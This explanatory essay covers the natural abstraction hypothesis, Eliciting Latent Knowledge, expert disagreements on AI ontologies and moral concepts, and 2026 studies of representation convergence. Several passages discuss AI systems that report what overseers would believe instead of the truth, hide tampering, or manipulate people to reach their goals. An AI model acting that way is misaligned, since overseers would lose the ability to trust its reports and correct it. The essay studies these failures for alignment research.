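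Suppose translating takes t(n) bits of program for a predictor of size n, and simulating a person takes s bits. The complexity penalty favours the translator only while t(n) < s. In this account, s depends on the human model and stays fixed as AI systems grow, but t(n) may keep rising. If the AI's physics moves from solid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields, each step makes it more complicated to say how many people are in a room. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that t(n) stays small for most human concepts, though the theorems on natural latents do not bound it.

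Penalizing computing time looked more promising. The simulator has to work out what a human would conclude from the video, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done, and this advantage might increase with the predictor's size. The breaker could answer only that the human reasoning might happen to be easy on all the training cases. Another idea was to compare pairs of nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and the other with invisible tampering. A reporter that reports tampering only where people can see it would be exposed by its inconsistent answers, unless it has learned to keep them consistent. The paper left both ideas open.

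"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) does not claim that alien ontologies are likely. It treats a mismatch like the one between solid objects and atoms as a useful example, but one that is improbable in practice. A system might instead predict society from principles that never mention individual people. The report's main concern is messy models that do not match any level of description people would recognise. Language models in 2021 already contained some structures that researchers could identify and much that they could not. The report describes it as plausible that such models think mostly in human concepts, but says that nobody knew enough to be confident.

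### Reasons for planning for the worst

Christiano and colleagues give several arguments for a worst-case standard, even if the optimistic story is plausible. A method that relies on people outsmarting an AI could fail soon after AI reaches human level, leaving little time to invent another. Tests may not reveal the problem in advance, just as the two reporters behave identically until the vault's AI finds a trick that nobody can detect. If a method works for any predictor, its designers also don't need to forecast what training will produce.

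The paper also describes worst-case research as faster. Researchers can check many methods on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and can study problems that current models are too weak to display. The paper suggests that a method that works in every case may even be easier to find than one that only works in practice, because researchers can look for it using very simple examples.

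The authors acknowledge that real networks, unlike their simple examples, do not reason with one large Bayes net. They argue that a method for real networks would be suspect if it failed on something so simple, and that a realistic predictor will probably do some reasoning of this kind, along with much else. That is a decent reason to require success on the simple case, but success there would not show that the method works on a real network.

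Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that the problem has a worst-case solution and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. He and his co-authors could not say whether ontology identification made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty, since a predictor might also contain learning processes or goals of its own. They also had no formal definition of what it means for a system to know something, and could not specify exactly what a direct translator should compute or explain why a suitable translation must exist.

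One could object that this means an even chance of pursuing something impossible while the systems people actually build go unstudied. Many machine-learning researchers had told the authors that such theory has poor feedback and little connection to real risks. They answered that the game provides feedback because a method either survives a precise story about how it could fail or does not. They also expected the work to be useful even if it failed. Experimenters can use the known ways a reporter goes wrong to decide what to measure, and developers can combine the rejected methods. A cautious developer could train many reporters in different ways and distrust a video if any of them reported tampering.

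This answers the objection that the work would be wasted better than the objection that no worst-case method exists. If none exists, the work is valuable only for its by-products, and research aimed directly at likely systems might have produced those with less effort. The paper's strongest reply is that the alternatives also rest on hope. It argues that people who expect alignment to go well in practice tend to assume either that honest answers will be easy to get from very capable systems or that weaker systems will be enough to reach a safer situation. A worst-case method would remove the need to rely on either assumption.

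In 2021 ARC expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding clearly why the problem is hard. As of 2026, no method appears to meet the worst-case standard. ARC has since put much of its effort into a related project, which looks for formal explanations of why a network behaves as it does. These explanations would not have to make sense to a person, so they would not depend on the network having human concepts.

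### Yudkowsky and reflective concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He is more pessimistic than ARC, which asks what to do if people can't understand an AI's thinking. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he called AI thought "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and doubted that it would translate into anything people could understand.

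Wentworth takes this to be the main source of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he works out what he would believe if the natural abstraction hypothesis were false. If the translation of a human concept were too long to fit inside the AI, nobody could get the AI to follow instructions faithfully. An AI that valued keeping humans around would value its own version of "human", and might replace people with something that met the description but took fewer resources. In that world, Wentworth would consider a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is right about AI ontologies at 10 to 20 per cent.

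Yudkowsky's reply under the post was milder than his list. He expected humans and AIs to share some concepts for the purely predictive parts of the natural world, and would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of an electron inside an AI. He expected less agreement on concepts to do with action, and least of all on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works. For example, people call something easy to understand because understanding takes them effort. An AI might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them and have no general concept of ease, although Yudkowsky allowed that even here there might be a match. He argued that human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. An AI could therefore agree with us about chemistry but lack the concepts we would use to state its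 goals.

The two statements differ considerably. Martin Randall, a commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, compared them and could not tell whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind or had only written more carefully the second time. The later statement is easier to test because it predicts where networks and people should agree and where they should not.

Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, thought AI ontologies would include human values. Human behaviour, like human values, depends on what goes on inside people, so an AI that predicts people efficiently should represent what they are trying to achieve. This is persuasive for values as facts about people, which are part of the world an AI has to predict. It gives less reason to expect AIs to share human concepts such as corrigibility, which describe the AI itself.

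David Jilk objected to the extreme version of the worry, arguing that an AI with an ontology wholly unrelated to ours could not read our science books. It would have to rediscover physics through slow experiments, and people would have decades to switch it off. If it could learn our science, he argued, it could probably learn our values too. Wentworth, arguing elsewhere in the thread for a position he does not hold, described an AI that avoids this problem because it can deal with people successfully without using any of their concepts. It models everything as quantum fields, simulates how people would react to different sounds from its loudspeaker, and emits whichever sounds lead to the results it wants.

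Someone then asked why the missing concepts would matter, since such an AI could predict whether a person would accept a result. Another participant replied that the prediction has a definite meaning only while there is a real person to predict. When nobody is watching the AI or able to follow what it does, "would a person accept this?" refers to whatever stand-in the AI learned during training, and in an alien ontology that stand-in may behave strangely. Ebenezer Dukakis answered that this is the general problem of learning rules that hold beyond the training data, and is separate from alien concepts. The vault example supports this, since a human simulator gives the wrong answer there while using ordinary human concepts.

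Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI at the goal its builders intend, even if a short translation exists. He guessed that this accounted for more of his disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth answered that he does not expect ordinary training to reliably instill the intended goal either. He puts his hopes in other techniques, such as finding the part of a system that searches for plans and giving it a new target.

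### Christiano and the difficulty of checking

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traced his disagreement with Christiano to a different question, whether people can usually check that a solution is good. He suggested that Christiano thinks they can, and that they can therefore delegate alignment research to AI. Wentworth thinks most of the products in his house have flaws that he hasn't noticed but would have paid to avoid, and he expects AI-written alignment research to have hidden flaws too.

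Several commenters rejected this account of Christiano's views. One, whom others in the thread call Rohin, said the claim is only that checking a thing is easier than making it. On this view, hidden flaws in a refrigerator are counterevidence only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Rohin's case for delegation also does not require checking to be easy. If people have built AIs twice as clever as themselves and those AIs are aligned, their help should improve the odds of aligning the next ones. If the AIs are not aligned, further research by humans alone would probably not have changed much.

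ARC's report also does not fit Wentworth's description well, because it is about a case in which people cannot check whether a diamond is still in a room. Christiano had not replied to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. A commenter on the post noted that he had withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety after taking a job with the US government, so his published views may be out of date.

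Wentworth's narrower and stronger claim is that a single property blocks delegation if it is both necessary for survival and hard to check. One of his examples is whether an AI's notion of "human" or "dead" extends to new cases the way ours does. This is another case of ontology mismatch, and here he and ARC largely agree about what people would need to find out.

### What convergence would change

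If networks do converge on human concepts, Christiano and colleagues could easily accept this, since they had already called it plausible. It would mean that the ontology mismatch they describe might never occur. Similarity scores would still not persuade them to drop the worst-case demand, because the scores can make an alien ontology unlikely without ruling it out. A proof that every efficient predictor contains short translations of human concepts would be different, because the builder could use it to rule out the breaker's story.

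Even if networks converge on human concepts, training would still have to select the direct translator over the human simulator. A predictor that uses human concepts and has to predict people will probably have a concept of what people believe. A human simulator could then read off "people think the diamond is there" as easily as a direct translator reads off "the diamond is there". Convergence would shorten both programs, so a penalty on length might no longer favour either. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" raises a version of this worry when it discusses searching a network for a single neuron that tracks the diamond.

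Yudkowsky already accepts some convergence on predictive concepts, so agreement between networks about photographs or physical objects should not move him much. Agreement about effort, consent or correction would count against his view of ontologies, but it would not resolve his doubt that people can point an AI at any goal they choose. Wentworth expects convergence, so finding it would mostly confirm his view, and he would still face the problems of pointing and checking. For all three, convergence would help people locate concepts inside an AI, but its value for safety would depend on whether those concepts still matched ours in situations that people cannot judge for themselves.

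## The view that convergence is real but depends on shared conditions

Whether an AI's concepts keep matching ours in situations that people cannot judge depends partly on why they match. Kulveit, a researcher at Charles University in Prague, borrowed an explanation from biology in his essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published on 15 May 2026. He thinks people and machines often arrive at the same concepts but may stop doing so when the conditions of learning change.

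### Sharks, dolphins and squid

Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies. All of them needed to move through water quickly without wasting energy, which favours a streamlined shape. Biologists call this convergent evolution. The shape also depends on a spine, which evolved only once and which all three groups inherited. Squid hunt in the same water but have no spine, and they look very different from sharks.

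Kulveit similarly expects learners to reach the same concepts if they have similar data, pressures and goals, and if there are few good solutions. Some of these pressures affect every learner. Computation uses energy, so any system benefits from describing the world briefly. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has about 10²⁵ variables, but the apple moves as one object, so a few numbers such as position and momentum are often enough. Arithmetic also saves effort, because 3 + 2 = 5 holds for both sheep and coins.

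Other conditions are much less universal. Human concepts centre on things that measure about a metre, last about a second or weigh about a kilogram. An animal that relies on sonar would form different concepts from one that relies on sight. Kulveit uses imaginary aliens to show how much each shared condition should add to convergence.

| What the aliens share with us | Concepts they should also share |
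|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, cause and effect |
| Also a similar size and similar surroundings | Solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools, obstacles, boundaries, markets |
| Also the study of Earth, or training on human data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

The hypothesis gives no reason to expect aliens to have the concepts in a given row if they meet only the conditions in the rows above it. A mind living in a cloud of gas, for example, might know geometry but have no use for "container". Current AI systems belong in the bottom row. Kulveit calls them alien minds that have already landed, and notes that vision networks learn a concept of apples from raw photographs.

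### Two explanations for the same agreement

Wentworth's hypothesis combines a claim about the world with a claim about the minds that learn from it, and Kulveit separates the two. Some abstractions may be features of the world, as temperature seems to be. Others may depend on the learners, who settle on the same concept because they have similar senses, tasks or architectures. Other kinds of learners might do just as well with a different concept.

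Agreement among similar learners fits both explanations. If two networks trained on internet photographs have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing under either explanation, finding that they agree does not change the odds between the two. Similarly, a biologist who had seen only sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins could not tell whether the water alone produced their shape or whether the spine mattered too. Seeing a squid, which has no spine, would help. The equivalent for concepts is a learner with different data, a different architecture or different goals. Researchers have begun controlled tests of this kind. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, training on several tasks aligned networks' representations, but some tasks disrupted the alignment.

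A reply to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that languages, cultures and even academic fields form different abstractions, although human brains are nearly identical. This is a problem for the strongest form of the hypothesis, but less of one for Wentworth's milder claim that a learner may lack a natural concept but can pick it up quickly, since people do learn one another's concepts.

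Kulveit accepts that the theorems on natural latents identify one important source of convergence. He doubts that they show which concepts a particular learner will use, or whether those concepts will survive a change in training. He points to image classifiers, which usually agree with people but can mistake an apple for a toaster after a barely visible change to the picture.

One commenter on *convergent abstraction hypothesis* found it unclear how to distinguish convergence caused by the physical world from convergence caused by pressures that learners share. In the commenter's view, the pressures that matter are to predict well and to use little time and memory, and nearly every learner faces them. Collisions in a gas, for example, erase almost every detail except a few quantities, so any efficient predictor has to track those quantities. The physical world and the shared pressures would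 then be parts of the same explanation.

This is persuasive for gases. But the two explanations differ for concepts that learners share only if they also have similar goals or bodies, as they did for the two agents in the pixel game. The commenter accepted that a hypothesis with such extra conditions would lose the strength that made it interesting.

A weakness of Kulveit's version is that he does not say how similar the conditions have to be, so a defender could attribute any agreement to something the learners share and any disagreement to something they do not. Kulveit says the interesting task is to work out which concepts depend on which conditions, and most of that work remains to be done.

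Another commenter suggested comparing how learners generalise. One network labels a set of inputs, a second trains on those labels, and researchers check whether the two agree on new inputs. Many functions fit the same training labels. If the labels are yes or no, a function that fits them but guesses on other inputs would match the first network on 20 new inputs about once in a million tries. Agreement would therefore mean that both networks had narrowed the possibilities in the same way. Researchers could then vary the second network's design until the two stopped agreeing.

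### Clusters and information

Another objection is that if a concept is a cluster of similar things, it depends on how one measures similarity. Computers can store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, or as a hue, a saturation and a lightness. The colours (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) are both almost black. In the first system they are close together, about 14 units apart out of a possible 441. In the second, both have full saturation and the same low lightness, but their hues are a third of the colour wheel apart. According to this objection, the natural abstraction hypothesis requires one objectively right measure of similarity, whereas Kulveit's requires only that learners happen to use similar measures.

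A defender replied that research on natural abstractions avoids this choice by using information theory. In the defender's example, a smooth, reversible distortion stretches a scatter of dots from two overlapping groups until no clusters are visible. Each dot still contains the same information about which group it came from, and the shortest description of the whole scatter still involves two groups.

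The reply works for the theorems, because relabeling each of two parts reversibly does not change the information they share. It works less well for the scatter. A suitable distortion could turn the two groups into a single round blob, whose shortest description would mention only one group, so recovering the groups from single dots depends on the distortion being simple. If the dots came in pairs, with both dots in a pair from the same group, the link between them would survive any distortion of the individual dots. Natural latents rely on links of this kind.

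### Temperature and the ideal gas

Some critics of convergence dispute even the standard example of a natural abstraction, a gas. One critic with a background in theoretical physics and philosophy accepts that networks converge and that the theorems are sound, but doubts that nature comes divided into concepts that any observer would find.

The argument draws on an old debate about reduction, the explanation of one theory by a more basic one. In 1961, the philosopher Ernest Nagel held that one theory reduces to another if its laws follow from the other's, together with "bridge laws" that connect their vocabularies. The textbook bridge law identifies temperature with the average kinetic energy of molecules. The critic reads natural latents as a new kind of bridge law. On this reading, the natural abstraction hypothesis is a new form of convergent realism, the view that successive scientific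 theories get closer to the truth about a world that exists independently of us, and it faces the same objections.

The textbook bridge law, which identifies temperature with average kinetic energy, works for a dilute gas but not in general. At temperature T, a molecule in the gas has an average kinetic energy of 1.5kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A photon, or particle of light, in radiation at the same temperature has an average energy of about 2.7kT. Applying the gas rule to the light would therefore overestimate its temperature by a factor of about 1.8. The critic asks what temperature could be a latent *of* if no single microscopic property corresponds to it.

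A natural latent can have different microscopic bases in different parts of a system. If a hot box contains gas and light at the same temperature, that temperature satisfies redundancy and mediation just as it does for two chunks of gas, even though its microscopic basis differs between the gas and the light.

Entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a large-scale description, is a harder case. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists cannot count the arrangements directly. They divide the possibilities into small cells and count the cells. Smaller cells give a higher count, so the value of the entropy depends on a human choice. If physicists calculate entropy from the exact probabilities, without cells, it never increases in an isolated system.

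Some of the theory therefore depends on the chosen description, but temperature is not arbitrary. Changing the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy at every energy, so temperature, which depends only on how entropy changes with energy, stays the same. Physicists also choose which large-scale quantities to track, but the motion of the gas limits that choice because it soon wipes out most of the alternatives.

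Deriving thermodynamics from the behavior of molecules raises two further difficulties. The laws that govern molecules work equally well in reverse, so physicists who want to explain why entropy grows also have to assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. The standard counting argument also treats the particles as hardly interacting, which is false for liquids, although thermodynamics works for them too. The critic is right that nobody can derive the large-scale theory from the laws of molecules alone. But neither difficulty gives much reason to expect two learners to disagree about temperature, because the early universe is the same for every observer and thermometers work in liquids.

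### Different theories at different scales

The critic then extends the argument to physics as a whole. Under Galileo's law, falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, but in Newton's theory gravity weakens with height, by about 0.3 per cent at 10 kilometres. Strictly, Newton's theory contradicts Galileo's law. This is a bigger problem for Nagel's original account than for natural latents, whose theorems allow small errors.

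"Mass" is a harder case. In Newton's theory, the mass of a whole equals the sum of the masses of its parts, but in relativity a helium nucleus has slightly less mass than its protons and neutrons have separately. The two concepts agree closely in everyday cases but play different roles.

Sometimes neither of two neighbouring theories is enough on its own. For example, light reflected inside a cup forms a bright curve on the surface of the coffee. Ray theory predicts infinite brightness there. Wave theory gives a finite answer, but physicists need special approximations to extract the pattern from it, and they still use rays to describe its shape. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that such cases between theories are common in physics. The critic concludes that describing reality may require many theories, each with its own concepts, so a learner that gathers more data need not end up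 with one unified model.

If so, it is doubtful that all networks are approaching a single representation of reality. This matters less for shared concepts, because people and AI systems working at the same scale could still use the same patch. The greater risk to shared concepts is an AI that works at scales where people have no good theory.

The critic also argues that training data reflects human choices. Cameras mostly record the wavelengths people can see, microphones record the pitches people can hear, and people decide what is worth recording. So even Kulveit's raw photographs of apples reflect human selection. Wentworth's remark about infrared and radio waves is a partial answer, since people have built instruments that detect what they cannot sense. The critic replies that people's theories guide which instruments they build. For example, physicists built the Large Hadron Collider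 partly because theory had predicted the Higgs boson.

The critic thinks a network trained only on simulations of quantum systems or galaxies might form concepts that do not translate into ours, but reports no experiment. Such a network would be a weak test anyway, because Wentworth's claim allows for concepts that a learner has had no chance to form. A stronger test would train two networks on the same system at the same scale, using data from very different instruments, and check whether their concepts translate. Until someone runs that test, anyone who relies on shared concepts is relying partly on developers continuing to train AI on human data, which they could stop doing.

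### Natural or contingent goodness

The disagreement matters most for moral concepts. Some users of Claude Opus 3, a language model from Anthropic, believe that it learned a general and perhaps natural concept of goodness in training. In Kulveit's analysis, if the concept is natural, different and more capable systems should learn it too, and handing important decisions to AI becomes safer. Refusing to do so would even carry a risk, because people might train a good system to serve narrower interests.

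If the concept is merely convergent, the model may agree with people in nearly every familiar case for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. A planner that searched for the plan the model rated highest could then find one of the rare plans on which the model and people disagree, as the search in the vault could find a fake diamond. Kulveit therefore worries about further training by reward, and about schemes that use a model's own values to guide more powerful successors. He says he does not know which of the two cases holds.

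In *Dialogue*, a 2026 debate with the more sceptical Gabriel Alfour, the researcher known as davidad argued that leading models had grasped a natural concept of goodness at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He reasoned that the most efficient way to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. Alfour replied that neither people nor machines have found such a concept. If they had, it should help to settle questions such as abortion, or what someone with unchecked power ought to do.

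Davidad's attempted answer on abortion gave great weight to whether a fetus could survive outside the womb. Alfour objected that babies cannot survive without care either, and that inventing a better incubator should not change the moral question much. Their disagreement shows how hard it would be to recognise a natural concept, though it does not show that none exists.

Davidad's evidence is also hard to check. He conceded that models often deceive their users, and compared them to a student who understands calculus but makes mistakes in an exam. He thinks existing benchmarks measure the concept badly and that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours. Alfour answered that long conversations with a model also reshape the judge's own tastes and associations. Davidad said his confidence had returned through talking to language models, and accepted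 that some readers would find this suspicious.

Other commenters on Kulveit's essay suggested that if human moral instincts evolved for life in large groups of mostly unrelated primates, human cultures might share an idea of goodness that intelligent insects living in colonies would lack. One commenter replied that people understand complete selfishness and complete altruism without being completely selfish or altruistic themselves. A language model could likewise learn the human concept of goodness from human writing without having the instincts. The commenter who defended natural abstractions against Kulveit's distinction guessed that goodness is not a natural abstraction.

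Whether goodness is natural or contingent affects what people should let AI systems do. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that are aligned, coherent and well tested, and whose values change as they reflect on moral arguments. If goodness is natural, such reflection could correct the mistakes people have passed on. If it is contingent, reflection could lead the systems, through steps that each seem reasonable, to values people would not endorse. One commenter asked Kulveit how people could tell, before handing their future to an AI, whether its idea of goodness differed from theirs, but nobody in the discussion proposed a test.

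## Whether representations grow more alike as models improve

Researchers can measure whether two networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways, though nobody knows how to test whether a model's concept of goodness matches ours. The argument from convergence starts with the claim that networks do arrange inputs similarly, and more so as they improve. In 2026, four teams re-examined the best-known evidence for this claim and reached conflicting conclusions, largely because they measured similarity differently.

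### Two scores

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, takes every pair of inputs into account. For each network, one subtracts the average vector from all the vectors, then multiplies the vectors for inputs i and j entry by entry and adds the products. Call the result Kᵢⱼ in one network and Lᵢⱼ in the other. It is positive if the two inputs lie on the same side of the average and negative if they lie on opposite sides. The simplest version, linear CKA, is

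CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all i and j. The score is 1 when one set of values is a scaled copy of the other, and it approaches 0 when the two are unrelated. Rotating a network's vectors does not change it.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, or mKNN, depends only on which inputs are close together. Let A(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in one network, and B(i) the k closest in the other. With n inputs,

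mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

which is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. The exact distances do not matter, and neither does the arrangement of inputs that are far apart.

The dog, cat and jellyfish example shows how the two measures differ. Networks A and B, which differ by a rotation, score 1 on both. Linear CKA between A and the stretched network C is 0.97, because the dog and the jellyfish are still at opposite ends with the cat between them. With k = 1, mKNN between A and C is only 0.67, because the cat's nearest neighbour changes from the dog to the jellyfish.

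With only three inputs, even a score of 0.67 means little. Matching A's animals to C's at random would give an average score of 0.54 for CKA and 0.5 for mKNN. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated networks would get.

### Pictures and their captions

Some of the evidence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* comes from a comparison of 78 vision networks. The paper compares how they represent 1,000 photographs of places and counts how many of 19 other visual tasks each network handles well. Each photograph had similar nearest neighbours across the networks that handled many tasks, while the weaker networks varied more.

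Their best-known experiment compares networks that learned from different kinds of data. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision networks and the images' captions to language models. For each image, they listed the ten other images that the vision network placed closest to it, and the ten other captions that the language model placed closest to its caption. The mKNN score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. Because nobody knows in advance which layers will match, the team tried every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

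The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The team measured each model's ability by how well it predicted a large sample of web text, and found that overlap with vision networks rose roughly linearly with this ability. Better vision networks also overlapped more with the language models. Overlap was highest for CLIP, a vision network trained on images with captions, but decreased when CLIP was trained further on image classification. Longer and more detailed captions also increased the overlap.

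The highest score was 0.16, so an image and its caption had an average of 1.6 neighbours in common out of ten. Two unrelated arrangements would share a fraction k/(n − 1) of their neighbours, here 10/1,023 or about 0.01, so the best pair of networks scored about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or reflects major differences.

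They also acknowledged that a network trained only on text and one trained only on images cannot match completely, because words may not convey the experience of watching a solar eclipse and a photograph can hardly express a belief in free speech. Their mathematical argument for convergence holds strictly only when each observation preserves all the information about the event behind it. They saw less convergence in robotics, and thought that systems built for one narrow task might not converge at all.

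They first used CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between networks trained on the same kind of data. They then switched to mKNN, reasoning that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important. That is a decent reason, but after the switch the evidence for convergence came mostly from the score that depends least on the overall arrangement of the representations.

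### Why larger models score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models being compared have nothing in common. They traced this to width and depth, which tend to increase together as models get larger.

One cause is width, the number of entries in each vector. If two networks' vectors contain only random numbers, their CKA should be zero. But when the vectors have many entries and there are few inputs, some of the random patterns match by chance, and the expected score grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs. That ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8 across the 204 pairs of models studied. Width does not affect the chance level of mKNN, which is k/(n − 1) for any network.

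The other cause is depth, the number of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600. The best of 1,600 accidental matches will usually be better than the best of 144. Gröger and colleagues checked this with layers of random numbers, and the highest CKA rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128.

They corrected for both causes with a permutation test, which estimates the chance level for each pair of models separately.

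1. Compute the score for every pair of layers, with each image matched to its own caption, and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image goes with a random caption, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model.
3. Search all the pairs of layers again and keep the highest score from the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the search many times, for example 200, to see what the whole procedure produces when there is no relationship to find.
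5. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one. The 191st smallest of the 201 is the threshold τ, which a score should exceed by accident no more than 5 per cent of the time.
6. Convert the real score s into a calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling the captions breaks the link between each image and its caption but leaves every vector unchanged, so the shuffled scores come from networks of the same width and depth. A perfect match still gets a calibrated score of 1.

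The team then repeated the experiment with the 1,024 Wikipedia images. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for another measure of overall shape, based on how well one set of vectors can be rotated onto the other, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. The team also tried a version of CKA that gives most weight to nearby inputs and found no similarity above chance after calibration, so the networks did not seem to agree even on short distances.

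Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs they place near each other, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic representation hypothesis, because networks can share neighbours without sharing their overall geometry, but not the reverse. The researchers pointed out that similarity has no natural scale. Calibration can show that two networks are more alike than chance would make them, but not how alike they must be to count as having converged.

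### A comparison set of 15 million

With only 1,024 assorted images to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbours because the set contains no closer matches. If the set includes a handful of vehicles, a photograph of a car will probably have the other vehicles as neighbours, and so will its caption. In a larger set, the vision network's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption that mentions the same make.

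Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *Back into Plato's Cave* by keeping the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and searching for their neighbours in larger sets, first about a million Wikipedia images and then 15 million captioned images from the wider web. Their main pair of models was DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without labels, and a version of OpenLLaMA.

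| With k = 10 | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| mKNN score | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Neighbours in common per query, out of 10 | 1.35 | 0.08 |
| Chance score, k/(n − 1) | 0.0098 | 0.00000067 |
| Score as a multiple of chance | 14 | 12,000 |

In the small set, the average query had more than one neighbour in common. In the large set, there was only about one common neighbour for every twelve queries. That is even further above chance than the result in the small set, since random lists would produce one common neighbour in about 150,000 queries. Koepke and colleagues put the large-set result at about 800 times chance, but that figure fits a set of one million. They argue that the multiple is the wrong measure, because two identical representations would have all their neighbours in common however large the set was. This seems right for the claim that networks are approaching a single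 representation.

The overlap held up much better between networks of the same kind, which makes the fall between images and captions informative. For two sizes of OpenLLaMA, the overlap at k = 1 stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the set grew to a million, and for two sizes of DINOv2 it stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Over the same range, the overlap between images and captions fell by a factor of about 50. Poor captions were not the main reason, since replacing them with descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores, but they still fell in the same way.

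The team also let k grow with the set by using neighbourhoods of 1 per cent of all items, or 150,000 neighbours in the set of 15 million. With these, the score hardly changed as the set grew. The vision network and the language model therefore place an item in the same large region of the data but differ on which items in that region are most like it.

The trend with ability also depends on neighbourhood size. Among a million items, more capable language models no longer matched the vision network noticeably better at k = 10, but they did when the neighbourhood was 1 per cent of the set. In the original experiment, ten neighbours out of 1,024 already made up about 1 per cent. The neighbourhoods that survived calibration in the EPFL study were also about 1 per cent of the set, so "local" there means something like a broad category.

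Koepke and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 55 language models, including recent ones, to check whether the original trend had continued. They fitted a line to the models from the 2024 experiment, then used R² to measure how well it predicted the overlap of models that beat the strongest of the original ones on at least one test. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

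When ability was measured by predicting text or completing everyday scenarios, the line still had some value, with an R² of 0.49 and 0.30 respectively. On tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. The recent models were much better at these tasks, but their overlap with DINOv2 had levelled off. This was true for all four sizes of DINOv2, and also when the team left out language models that had received further training after learning to predict text. But because the vision networks were not improved at the same time, we can't tell whether convergence has stopped or whether the vision networks limit how far it can go.

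### Categories and finer distinctions

To compare vision networks with language models, the team used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They ranked all pairs of images by distance in each network and correlated the rankings. The correlation was about 0.82 between vision networks from different families and 0.95 between those in the same family. Between a vision network and a language model given long descriptions of the images, it was only 51 to 58 per cent of the level for two vision networks.

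Most of the agreement was in a few directions. When the team kept only the three directions in which each network's vectors varied most, the correlation for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. Including all the other directions lowered it to 0.55. Networks of the same kind agreed about those other directions, so they were not noise. Longer descriptions narrowed the gap, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

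This fits the idea that images and text lead to the same broad categories but different details. One comparison in the study fits it less well. The correlation between vision and language networks was 0.79 when computed only from the average positions of the categories, or 84 per cent of the lowest value for two vision networks. Within single categories, it was 77 to 85 per cent of the level for vision networks. By this measure, vision and language networks fall short of the agreement between vision networks by about as much between categories as within them. The case that they agree on broad categories but differ in the details therefore rests more on the neighbour results and the analysis of directions.

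### Relations and distances

CKA covers inputs that are far apart as well as close ones, and its value depends on how similar they are, whereas mKNN covers only close inputs and depends only on which ones they are. Either difference could explain why calibration weakens the trend for CKA but not for mKNN. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*

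You and his co-authors needed a measure that covers the whole data set but ignores distances. They used minimum spanning trees. Such a tree connects all 1,024 inputs with 1,023 links, so that there is a path between any two inputs and the total length of the links is as small as possible. They built one tree for each network and calculated the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. After calibration, this share was above chance for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, and it generally rose with the models' capability. Its correlation with mKNN was 0.97.

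They then added a requirement that the distances should match. In this version, a neighbour or link that two networks have in common counts for

w = exp(−|ln a − ln b| / t),

where a and b are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and t is the tolerance. If one network makes the link 10 per cent longer than the other does, it counts for 0.91 when t is 1, for 0.39 when t is 0.1, and for almost nothing when t is 0.01. At those three tolerances, the average score for neighbours fell to 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its original value. The score for trees fell to 83, 35 and 5.5 per cent.

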